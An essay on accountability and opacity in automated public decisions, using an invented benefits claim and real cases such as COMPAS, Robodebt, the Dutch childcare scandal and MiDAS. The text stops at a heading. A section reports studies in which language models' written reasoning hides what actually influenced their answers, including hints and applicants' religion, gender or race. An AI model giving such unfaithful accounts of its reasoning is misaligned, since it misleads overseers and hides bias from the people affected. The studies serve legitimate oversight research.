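# Opacity in automated decision-making and who oversees the overseers

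## What is an automated decision, and what would make someone answerable for it?

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that largely determines one. Banks use these systems to grant or refuse credit, employers to sift job applications, and public agencies to award benefits and look for fraud. Sometimes the software acts alone, but in government an official more often makes the final decision after software has done part of the work. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, calls this mixed decision-making.

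Anyone defining an automated decision has some choice about how much the software must contribute. Canada's federal government chose a broad definition. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes producing a summary that an officer reads before deciding. The guide excludes a program that only checks whether an applicant is 18, where a regulation clearly requires this, because the check involves no judgement. Arguably the age check should count too, because if the file has the wrong date of birth, the program will reject someone who qualifies, and that person needs to find out why just as much as someone with a bad fraud score does.

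The age check is at the simple end of a range. People wrote the rule in advance, and anyone who has the rule and the right date of birth can redo the decision by hand. For a statistical score, programmers instead give software thousands of past cases, and the software adjusts numerical weights on features of those cases, such as income and earlier claims, until the weighted combination predicts the known outcomes reasonably well. It then applies those weights to a new applicant, and an official sees a number, such as an estimated probability of fraud. The number describes how people with similar records turned out and is not a finding about this applicant.

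The newest tools are language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text to write text in response to instructions. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses one to condense the transcripts of asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-4o. In pilots during 2024 the tool saved an average of 23 minutes a case, according to the immigration news service EIN, and the Home Office reported no apparent effect on the quality of decisions. The ministry's evaluators also removed nearly one summary in ten as too flawed, according to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports a higher rate, with 45 of the 203 summaries that the Home Office checked failing. The Home Office has not published its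 marking form, so it is hard to tell whether the two figures measure the same fault.

It is unclear whether a summary can "largely settle" an asylum claim, since an official still decides. But on Illingworth's account, the summary is what the official reads, and if it omits the one episode of persecution that matters, the official may never learn of it.

Agencies tend to answer this worry by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. Robert Orifici of the US Department of Veterans Affairs told a congressional hearing in 2026 that a trained employee decides every disability claim, as FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports. That April the department's inspector general had found 8,000 automated decisions or letters, in the separate pension and fiduciary service, that omitted findings in the claimant's favour and summarised the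 evidence incompletely. Both statements can be true, because an employee who relies on an incomplete summary still decides the claim, even though the software has shaped the result.

### One claim, from form to appeal

An invented case helps distinguish the parties. Ruth Dacey cleans offices, earns 1,260 euros a month and applies to her city for help with the rent. A clerk copying her paper form into the computer mistakenly enters her income as 260 euros. The city's software compares that figure with the tax record, finds a gap of 1,000 euros and returns a score of 87 out of 100 for the risk of a false statement. An official with forty files to clear that day sees the score but not the two income figures behind it, and refuses the claim. A week later Ruth gets a letter that gives only one reason, that she does not meet the conditions of entitlement. She asks the office to look again. A second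 official looks at the same screen and confirms the refusal, and Ruth appeals to a tribunal.

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority (European Commission, *Article 3*). Here the provider is the software company that built and sold the scoring tool, and the deployer is the city's benefits office. If the city had written the software itself, it would be both.

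The official who opened Ruth's file had the job of catching mistakes like this one. That makes the official an overseer, which is any person, body or program whose task is to detect and correct errors or abuse by a decision system or another overseer. Other overseers are less directly involved in the decision. An auditor might test a sample of the office's scored claims against a written standard. A regulator might demand documents from the company or the city, and penalise either. The tribunal can set the refusal aside, and a higher court can correct the tribunal.

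The mistake was trivial, but nobody after the clerk had both a reason and an opportunity to compare the two income figures.

### Owing someone an account

Who is answerable for Ruth's refusal is a question of accountability, a word people use loosely for anything from openness to good service. Mark Bovens's 2007 paper, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist.

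Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of a sanction, since some consider reporting and debate enough. Bovens thinks it does, because without that possibility the actor is merely providing information. He defines sanctions broadly. In many countries an ombudsman, a public official who investigates complaints, has no formal power to punish anyone but still wins redress for people, and an audit office that exposes waste can leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

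In Ruth's case, the definition translates into practical needs. She has to know that a score played a part. The office's letter did not mention it, so she will probably assume that she earns too much and argue the wrong case. She also needs a reason for the refusal that is detailed enough to dispute. "Does not meet the conditions of entitlement" gives her no specific claim to deny, whereas "you declared 260 euros and the tax record shows 1,260" would let her settle the matter in one phone call.

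The tribunal needs the paper form, the figure as the clerk typed it, the score, and some record of what the official did with it. Busuioc points out that mixed decisions call for inquiry into both how the software arrived at its output and what part that output played in the human decision. The tribunal therefore has to examine the official's ten minutes with the file as well as the 87. To be a competent forum, it also needs the legal power to demand evidence from the company as well as the city, and enough expertise to understand that evidence. Finally, it must be able to provide a remedy, because Ruth would still owe the rent if it could only express regret.

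Canada has turned most of this list into rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive requires federal departments to give notice that they will use an automated system in a decision, explain the decision afterwards, document it, and tell people how to challenge it. A department that buys proprietary software must keep the right to access and test it for an audit or a court case. The requirements are stricter when the stakes are higher. Departments don't have to give advance notice at the lowest impact level, and a person must make the final decision at the higher levels.

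According to Open Rights Group's *Digital Privacy*, Britain's Home Office does not tell asylum applicants that it uses the AI tools, does not let them see or correct the summaries of their own interviews, and has not entered the tools in the government's public register of algorithms. Open Rights Group campaigns against the tools, but the gap it describes is serious whatever one's view of them, because an applicant can hardly complain that a summary left something out if she does not know it exists.

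Even with good records, the tribunal would face what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders struggle to tell who should answer for it. A forum can pursue the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member alike, or each individual for their own share. Courts often choose the organisation, which spares them from working out which official did what. This makes sense for Ruth because the city can pay her. It works less well if the fault lies in the scoring tool, since the company never dealt with Ruth and owes her no explanation unless a law or a contract creates a duty.

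Public bodies complain that they answer to too many forums at once. A tribunal cares about legality, an audit office about money, and a city council about votes, and their standards can conflict. Bovens warns that overly rigorous control can turn agencies into rule-obsessed bureaucracies. A benefits office that has to defend every approval to fraud investigators and every refusal to a tribunal may well protect itself by delaying both. So adding another forum may not always help people like Ruth.

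### Transparency, responsibility and liability

If the city published the scoring tool's code and weights, that would provide transparency, but it would not make anyone accountable, because no particular body would have to read the material and nobody would have to answer questions about it. Bovens and Busuioc agree that openness is necessary for accountability but not sufficient.

Responsibility concerns who did something, or whose job it was. The clerk is responsible for the typing error in this sense, even if no forum ever asks the clerk about it. Responsibility is easy to confuse with accountability, and several European languages, including French, German and Dutch, have no separate word for accountability.

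Legal liability is narrower still, and means that the law can make someone pay compensation or suffer a penalty. A minister who resigns after parliament scrutinises a failed computer system has faced consequences without being liable. A company that settles a lawsuit may pay a large sum without explaining anything.

### Why better code would not be enough

Deborah Johnson argued in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (2022) that accountability is a social practice, something people do with and to one another, and that no property of a program could supply it. On her view, if publishing the code does not make anyone answerable, software that explains itself will not either.

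Johnson starts from the actor in Bovens's definition of accountability. An actor must be able to have an obligation, explain its behaviour, respond to questions and face consequences. Algorithms can do none of this, so the actors must be the people and organisations that design and use them. Johnson anticipates the objection that a programmer could give an algorithm the duty to explain itself, and she answers that "duty" is then only a metaphor.

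Part of this is out of date, because a current language model will produce an explanation on request and keep answering questions about it. The argument still holds because it doesn't require all of those abilities to be missing. Ruth's tribunal cannot fine a scoring program or end its career, and if the city has to switch the program off, the city bears the loss.

Johnson also revises Bovens's account, arguing that people build accountability by practising it. Bovens describes relationships that already exist, in which both sides accept that the actor owes an explanation. Taken strictly, this would mean that a president who denies owing the public any explanation is not accountable, which seems wrong. In Johnson's account, a forum demands an explanation, the actor responds, perhaps badly, and the expectation grows stronger. A company that answers complaints about pollution with a report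 on its charitable giving dodges the question, but by reporting at all it concedes that someone was entitled to ask.

When Johnson wrote, the practice mostly lacked norms. She compares it with a bridge collapse, where investigators ask whether the failed beam had a flaw, whether the designers specified the wrong dimensions, whether the builders installed it badly, and whether someone let too much weight onto the bridge. They can answer because each task has a standard and somebody who had to meet it. No comparable public standards existed for choosing an algorithm's data or judging that its results were accurate enough. Ruth's city also has no rule about how high a score must be before an official may refuse a claim on it, or whether the official must first check the figures behind it. Canada's directive and the EU's AI Act now supply some norms on paper. By Johnson's reasoning, they will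 amount to accountability only once forums use them.

In one American case, a court held the government answerable for decisions made with a chatbot. In April 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit of the Trump administration, ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. One of them had pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He or she requested a yes or no and a very short reason. According to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026), the government argued in court that the chatbot's output had merely provided context. The judge disagreed, ruling that the classifications were the government's own because officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion.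 In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) held the terminations unconstitutional and beyond DOGE's legal powers.

The judge, McMahon, also discounted the signature on the termination letters, calling it a "fig leaf". The endowment's chair had let the letters go out under his name, but he could not explain why some grants survived and others did not. Johnson's conclusion that people must answer for the tool therefore leaves open which people, and the person who signed may not be the right one.

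In the grant-holders' case, the court could read the officials' spreadsheets, which gave the chatbot's reason beside each grant, alongside emails and sworn testimony. Ruth's tribunal, by contrast, may find only a number. It may be unable to see why the software returned an 87, because the company keeps its method secret, because nobody on the tribunal has the expertise to read it, or because the calculation is too complex for anyone to follow. The tribunal may also need oversight itself, since tribunals, auditors and regulators can be careless or too close to the organisations they check.

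## What makes a decision system opaque?

A decision system is opaque when someone who needs its reasons for an output has no way to learn them. The same system can be opaque to one person and clear to another. The engineer who built the city's scoring tool may know exactly why Ruth Dacey scored 87, while Ruth, the official and the tribunal do not. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper, *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the complexity of machine learning itself. People often confuse these forms, although each needs a different remedy.

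A decision system can be opaque because a company or government hides how it works from everyone outside, including experts. Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), an essay on Burrell's paper, gives the two usual motives for this secrecy. Rivals could copy a valuable method, and people who knew what counted could adjust their data to get a better result. Because the secrecy is a choice, changing the law can end it. A milder option is to let appointed inspectors see the system, much as regulators examine medicines.

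Technical illiteracy can make a system opaque without anyone intending it. The code may be public, but Ruth can't read it, and neither can most judges. Better teaching would help in the long run, and Burrell also suggests training journalists who can explain the code. A tribunal that has to decide a case next month would do better to appoint an expert.

Complexity can make a decision system opaque even to experts. Some methods combine so many factors, in so many ways, that nobody can translate the calculation into a reason, even with the full code. New laws and better education won't change that, so the solution is to build the system differently.

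### A secret score in a Wisconsin court

The case of Eric Loomis is an example of opacity caused by secrecy. Prosecutors in Wisconsin said that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool made by the company Northpointe. COMPAS rates defendants from one to ten for pretrial risk, the risk of any new offence and the risk of a violent one. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge cited the assessment among the reasons for refusing probation and imposed consecutive sentences totalling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

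Northpointe treated COMPAS as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighed the factors. Loomis argued that this violated his right to be sentenced based on accurate information, because he could not check the score. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected the argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that the report listed 21 questions and answers, including the number of times police had arrested him (12), and that he could have corrected any wrong answers. He could also have argued that other information showed the scores were inaccurate. The decision was 7-0, with two concurring opinions, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

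Checking the answers would catch a typing error, which is all Ruth would need, but it can't reveal that the tool gives a true answer too much weight. Loomis could confirm the twelve arrests, but he had no way of asking whether twelve arrests should raise a score by one point or four. David Thompson, an expert witness who also lacked access to the tool's workings, told the trial court that it did not even know whether the tool was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

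The justices limited how courts may use COMPAS scores. A score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community. Any report that contains one must also warn the judge that the developer has kept the weighting secret, that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies have raised questions about whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk, and that it needs regular checking as populations change. A judge who reads these warnings learns that information is missing but doesn't receive it, and so still has to guess how far to discount the score. The trial judge maintained that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, so it is hard to know whether the score harmed Loomis.

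The method behind the COMPAS score was probably not very complicated. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that experts designed COMPAS from surveys and their own knowledge, and that, judging from its documentation, people could follow the calculation if the company released it. If so, releasing the calculation would have been enough to resolve most of Loomis's complaint.

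### What 500 decision trees would tell Ruth

Suppose Ruth's city scored claims with a ten-line points card. One line adds 40 points if the applicant's declared income is more than 500 euros below the tax record, another adds 10 if the applicant has moved in the past year, and so on, up to a total of 100. An adviser could see from the card that 40 of Ruth's 87 points came from the income line, and that correcting her declared income from 260 euros to 1,260 would lower her score to 47.

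Now suppose that the city's software uses 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether the declared income is more than 480 euros below the tax record. If it is, the next might be whether the household has more than two members. After six questions, a claim reaches one of up to 64 (2⁶) end points, each of which classifies the claim as containing a false statement or not. Each route through a tree is a rule with six conditions, so 500 trees can hold 32,000 rules. The score is the percentage of trees that classify the claim as containing a false statement. Ruth's score of 87 means that 435 of the 500 trees did so.

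The city could publish all of this, and Ruth would still know little more about why her claim was refused. Her claim followed one route through each tree, so 500 rules applied to it, with up to 3,000 conditions between them. The 435 trees that decided against her used many different combinations of facts. Her income might appear in 300 of them, sometimes with her rent and sometimes with her household size, and in some trees it might matter only because of the answer to an earlier question. An expert could confirm that the software had counted correctly, but could not pick out one rule as the reason for the refusal.

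Designers accept the opacity of a system that combines many decision trees because combining them improves the predictions. A single tree tends to learn the quirks of the past cases used to build it. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (de Laat, 2017) explains that the software can instead draw several hundred random samples of those cases, grow a tree from each, and use the majority result. The quirks then tend to cancel out. Some versions also let each tree use only a random selection of the facts about each case, so that one strong predictor doesn't dominate.

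Publishing the software could still help Ruth's appeal. Someone with a working copy could enter her correct income and see the score fall, but they would first have to suspect that the income figure was wrong.

Neural networks are even harder to understand. They pass the facts of a case through layers of intermediate values connected by weights. An applicant could recognise "income more than 480 euros below the tax record" as a fact about herself, but a weight in the middle of a network usually doesn't correspond to anything she could name.

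### Whether a language model's reasons are its real ones

Language models are very large neural networks, some with hundreds of billions of weights. Unlike a forest of decision trees, a language model can write out its reasoning in ordinary words before it answers. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. If it were a reliable account of what drove the answer, an official could read it, which would remove much of the opacity that comes from complexity.

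To test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer, researchers usually plant a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint favouring one option, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions that influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in an earlier test by Chen and colleagues, it did so in only 25% of such cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young then tested 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and how a model was trained predicted its rate better than its size did.

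The answer depends a good deal on the model. It also depends on what counts as an admission, since three ways of marking the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the models' working about 87.5% of the time but in their final answers only about 28.6% of the time. This is the most troubling result for an office like Ruth's, because a busy official is likely to read only the final answer.

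Models trained to reason at length disclose such influences significantly more often than models without that training, according to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer right. It also cites evidence that models often keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Deciding on a one-page loan application probably takes less reasoning than solving a hard physics problem, so the finding about faithfulness may not apply to loan decisions.

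*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on job applications, loans and university admissions, changing one detail of each application at a time. When a sentence about the applicant's religion was varied, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, across 2,500 applications. Where the decision flipped, the reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the model refused one because the applicant's debts were "an insurmountable concern" and approved the other because good credit outweighed the same debts. A reviewer who saw only one of these explanations would have little reason to doubt it.

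In the hiring test, several models favoured women and applicants with names associated with Black Americans by roughly three to five points, without giving gender or race as a reason. These effects are small, and Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, fair or not. Still, *Thought Branches* (2025) also notes that models' reasoning about résumés "virtually never" mentions the influence of ethnicity or gender.

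Developers have since released stronger models than the ones in these tests, so the percentages have probably changed. It may also be possible to fix the problem through training. *Position* (2026) proposes rewarding models when their stated reasons match how they behave once the facts of a case change. For now, a tribunal that receives a language model's reasons should test them by changing the supposedly decisive fact and running the case again.

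### When several firms supply the parts

Burrell's three forms of opacity can all arise in a system from a single provider, but an organisation that combines several companies' products adds another source. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe this in hiring, where more than 250 AI tools are on sale. An employer might buy one firm's résumé parser, which sorts a résumé's contents into fields such as job titles and dates, and another firm's ranking tool, then set its own cut-off for interviews. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that a parser that is unbiased when tested alone can still contribute to discrimination when used with a particular ranking tool and cut-off.

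Suppose a résumé parser can't read a date format that is common in one country, so it leaves "years of experience" blank. This would do no harm if a person filled in the gap, but the ranking tool treats a blank as zero, and the employer has told it to drop anyone with less than three years' experience. Applicants from that country disappear from the list. The parser's maker never sees the ranking, the ranking tool's maker sees only blanks, and the employer sees a list that looks normal.

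When an employer's hiring system combines products from several vendors, nobody can see the whole system, including the companies involved. The vendors keep their methods from the employer and know little about how the employer uses their products. Job platforms may hold the applicant data needed to check the system, with no duty to share it. The parts also change separately, so one vendor's update may break a combination that used to work. Bovens's problem of many hands now extends across several companies, while anti-discrimination law mostly holds the employer liable for results that the employer lacks the means to investigate.

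Sharma and Molamohammadi's further claim, that no single party could audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated, seems too strong. They themselves recommend audits of the assembled system, and an employer could submit invented CVs and check which ones got through. That would show that applicants from one country were not getting through. Finding out why would be harder because it would require records from every firm in the chain, and employers would need to secure access to them by contract before anything went wrong. It is also unclear how often such failures happen, because Sharma and Molamohammadi reviewed research and law but did not measure a working system.

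### Does a decision system have to be opaque?

Rudin thinks that opacity is usually avoidable when the stakes are high. At least for tables of meaningful facts, such as age, income and past offences, Rudin calls it a myth that a model simple enough to understand must be less accurate. The main example is a one-sentence alternative to COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. On data from Broward County, Florida, this rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

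Anyone can see the rule about young men and object that it seems unfair to an 18-year-old with no record, but Loomis could not tell how COMPAS had used his age or sex.

Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin notes that if typists get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain an error. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, compared with about 3% for three entries.

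Rudin objects to the popular alternative of keeping the complicated model and building a second, simpler one to explain it. If the simple model matched the original perfectly, there would be no need for the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases. Even when the two models agree, they may reach the same result in different ways. Because race is correlated with age and criminal record, the second model may wrongly attribute the original's results to race even if the original uses only those two factors.

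*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that simple models cannot adequately handle many real problems, and cites Watson and colleagues' view that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. This is persuasive for medicine, since most patients would surely prefer an opaque scan reader that found more tumours to a transparent one that missed them.

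But this doesn't refute Rudin's claim about tables of facts, which most credit, benefits and reoffending tools use. Rudin's work on New York City's electrical grid also suggests that being able to read a model can help people improve it. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms the team tried differed in performance by at most 1%, but understanding the results let the team find faults in the data and make much larger gains. Rudin, who is only one researcher but has wide experience, reports never having met a high-stakes problem that required a fully opaque model.

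A more awkward objection is that nobody has a rigorous definition of "interpretable". *No silver bullet* makes this point and argues that even supposedly interpretable models need explaining. The lack of a definition matters because Rudin suggests a law against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs as well. A vendor could sell a 200-condition decision tree as interpretable. Rudin's weaker proposal would be easier to defend. It would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Without that comparison, Ruth's city cannot know whether its 500-tree model is more accurate than a ten-line one.

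A points card cannot summarise an asylum interview, so the Home Office's realistic alternative to its language model is to have an official read the full transcript.

*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that whether anyone can follow a system's calculation is often the wrong question. Somebody decided that the system was fit for its job. Anyone who had good reasons for that decision can state them, and outsiders can judge those reasons without following the calculation. Kroll calls it malpractice to make the decision without good reasons. Aircraft are also enormously complex, yet their makers give firm guarantees about safety. Kroll therefore wants organisations to disclose who set a system's requirements, what alternatives they considered, why they rejected them, and how they know that the system meets the requirements in practice.

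In Ruth's city, this means asking how many of last year's claims that scored above 85 turned out to contain a false statement, and how many contained only a typing error. The city could answer both questions even about a system of 500 trees, so the trees' complexity is a poor excuse if it has no answers.

Courts can order companies to disclose records about their decision systems. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered the health insurer UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict, a system at issue in disputes over ending patients' nursing and rehabilitation cover. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the order covered policies, training materials, employees' performance records and the workings of the company's AI review board. UnitedHealth had fought for years to limit what it disclosed.

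Kroll's approach is less useful to one person contesting one refusal. Evidence that the city's tool was right 95 times in 100 would be a decent reason to use it, but would not help Ruth prove that her refusal was one of the five errors. Kroll is sceptical of explaining each decision, partly because such explanations can miss discrimination against a whole group. That is a good reason to ask for design records and test results as well, but Ruth still needs to know about the 260 euros.

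### The case against publishing everything

De Laat starts from the position that organisations should publish everything, from the training data to the finished model, and then considers what might go wrong. The simplest objection is privacy, because the training data may contain details of thousands of people's debts, illnesses or benefit claims, which could end up anywhere once published. This is a strong reason to withhold the records, but not to withhold a points card, which contains no personal details.

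People can also game a system once they learn how it works. De Laat imagines tax evaders who learn that large charitable donations attract attention and so stop donating, and borrowers who discover that using credit cards counts against them and get rid of the cards. Neither group becomes more honest or more creditworthy, and the model becomes less accurate. Rudin replies that a system open to gaming was probably badly designed, because improving one's credit score ought to mean becoming a better borrower. That is fair where a model directly measures what it is meant to assess, but fraud detection often relies on indirect signs, and there de Laat's argument is stronger. He also notes that evasion has drawbacks for those who try it, and that people cannot change some signs, such as their age.

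In Ruth's case the danger is small. If the city announced that it compares declared income with tax records, the easiest way to pass the check would be to declare income accurately.

Publication can also stigmatise people. If a model treats ethnicity as a warning sign, announcing this may deepen the resentment of the people it singles out and encourage others to suspect them. De Laat counts this as a reason to restrict disclosure, but secrecy would prevent those people from challenging the practice. The risk of stigma seems a better argument against using ethnicity as a warning sign at all.

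Companies object that disclosure would hand their work to competitors. De Laat points out that some software firms prosper while publishing their code, but he accepts that most companies won't follow them voluntarily. The objection is weakest when a public body uses the tool to decide about people's liberty or income. Canada's directive already limits such secrecy for federal departments. If three published rules predict as well as COMPAS, the public seems to gain little from keeping its workings secret.

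De Laat's compromise would give oversight bodies full access under a duty of confidentiality, while people affected by a decision would receive an explanation of their own case. This deals with most of the dangers and is probably the best arrangement for fraud detection. But the oversight bodies would need staff who can make sense of 500 decision trees, and the public would have to trust their findings without seeing the evidence.

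## How has opacity let wrong decisions stand?

Public agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan have used software that wrongly billed people for repayment of benefits or contributed to false accusations of fraud. People inside and outside those agencies noticed the errors early, but the agencies carried on, in some cases for years. Australians are now arguing about a newer system that decides how much home care the government will fund for an older person.

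### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. People on unemployment benefit had reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held only the total each employer had paid them over a longer period, often a full year. The department's software compared the two, and if they didn't match, the department asked the person to explain the difference. If the person did not reply or had no payslips, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the period and recalculated the benefit.

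For example, someone might earn 13,000 dollars between July and December, lose the job, and then claim unemployment benefit from January to June while earning nothing. The software spreads the earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so it assumes the person earned 500 dollars in each, including the 13 on benefit. Under the rules of the time, a claimant could earn 104 dollars a fortnight without losing any benefit. The benefit then fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between 104 and 254 dollars, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. An income of 500 dollars therefore reduced the benefit by 75 + 147.60 = 222.60 dollars. Over 13 fortnights, this produces a debt of 2,893.80 dollars, although the person owes nothing. The software also understates the earnings from July to December, but that doesn't cancel the error because the person wasn't claiming benefit then.

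When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had wrongly claimed at least 1.763 billion dollars from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about 751 million dollars of this from 381,000 of them. Two mothers told the Royal Commission into the scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, that their sons had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

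Officials could have noticed the error. Before the scheme, they usually asked the employer for dates and amounts, and checked about 20,000 cases a year. With the new software, the department sent as many as 20,000 letters a week, and often no official looked at the file. People who received the letters knew when they had worked, but the early letters did not clearly explain the averaging or give the phone number of the team responsible. Some people had to find payslips from as far back as 2010.

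In 2014 government lawyers advised that averaging would be unlawful without new legislation, but the Royal Commission found that officials did not tell the cabinet. Colleen Taylor, who worked on the debts, warned the department's leaders in 2017. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. An appeal might have led to a public ruling, but the department did not appeal or change its practice. The national Ombudsman also investigated in 2017, but the Royal Commission found that officials had misled his office about the scheme's legality.

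The scheme ended after Deanna Amato, with Victoria Legal Aid's help, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was invalid and stopped relying on averaging alone. It later agreed to refund the money and, in the 2021 settlement, to pay 112 million dollars in compensation. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025, after lawyers had used the inquiry's evidence to reopen the claim, the government agreed to pay another 475 million dollars. Correcting individual cases was slow. An Ombudsman's report, which the law blog barnoldlaw (2021) quotes, covered complaints about missing records, delayed reassessments, interest charges and bankruptcy.

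### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk-classification model to estimate how likely each application for childcare benefit was to contain an error. The model was trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official checked the applications with the highest risk scores but, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), did not learn why they had scored highly.

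A high score could start an investigation, but it was usually the next step that ruined families, because the tax authority took an all-or-nothing approach to proof. For example, a mother might have to pay 1,000 euros of a 10,000-euro annual childcare bill, with the state paying the other 9,000. If she could prove payment of only 800, the authority could demand the whole 9,000 back. It also refused instalment plans to parents it labelled as acting deliberately or with gross negligence.

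The government at first estimated that about 26,000 parents had suffered, and it has since recognised around 40,000. It is unclear how many of them the model picked out. Many came under suspicion because officials had themselves chosen to investigate their childminding agency.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo saying that the authority had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors set it aside. The national ombudsman also recommended compensation that August. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, could have intervened but accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Parents who asked for their files sometimes received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out, so they struggled to find out what they were accused of.

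The Dutch tax authority stopped using nationality in the risk score in October 2018. Members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept pressing for documents. A parliamentary committee published its findings, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality.

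### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. It looked for signs of fraud by comparing what claimants had told the agency with what employers had reported paying them. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described one of its methods, which was to spread the wages employers reported for each quarter evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned 5,200 dollars in the first four weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned 400 dollars in each of the 13 weeks, and so to have lied about the nine weeks after the job ended.

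Michigan's unemployment agency made nearly the same mistake as Robodebt, but it accused people of fraud. It sent claimants a questionnaire that included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information. The questionnaire often went to an online account that the person had stopped using after finding work. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the software could find them guilty. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, so a claimant accused of receiving 2,000 dollars too much could owe 10,000 dollars in repayment and penalties, plus interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

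The agency later reviewed the fraud findings it had made between October 2013 and August 2015. Software alone had made 40,195 of them, and 85% of these were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were wrong. An earlier review of 22,427 automated findings had put the error rate at 93%, the figure people usually quote.

Agency staff were the obvious people to notice wrong decisions, but the agency had cut its workforce as it automated the work. Where staff took part, they still got more than two in five cases wrong. That error rate was lower than in cases handled without staff, but this doesn't prove that staff improved the decisions, since they may have received different sorts of cases. Claimants could appeal within 30 days, but many learned of the finding only when money was missing from their pay, and the notices rarely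 gave facts that they could dispute.

In April 2015 claimants and a trade union sued in federal court, and later that year the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases on its own. The state refunded about 21 million dollars. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay another 20 million dollars.

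### The Integrated Assessment Tool

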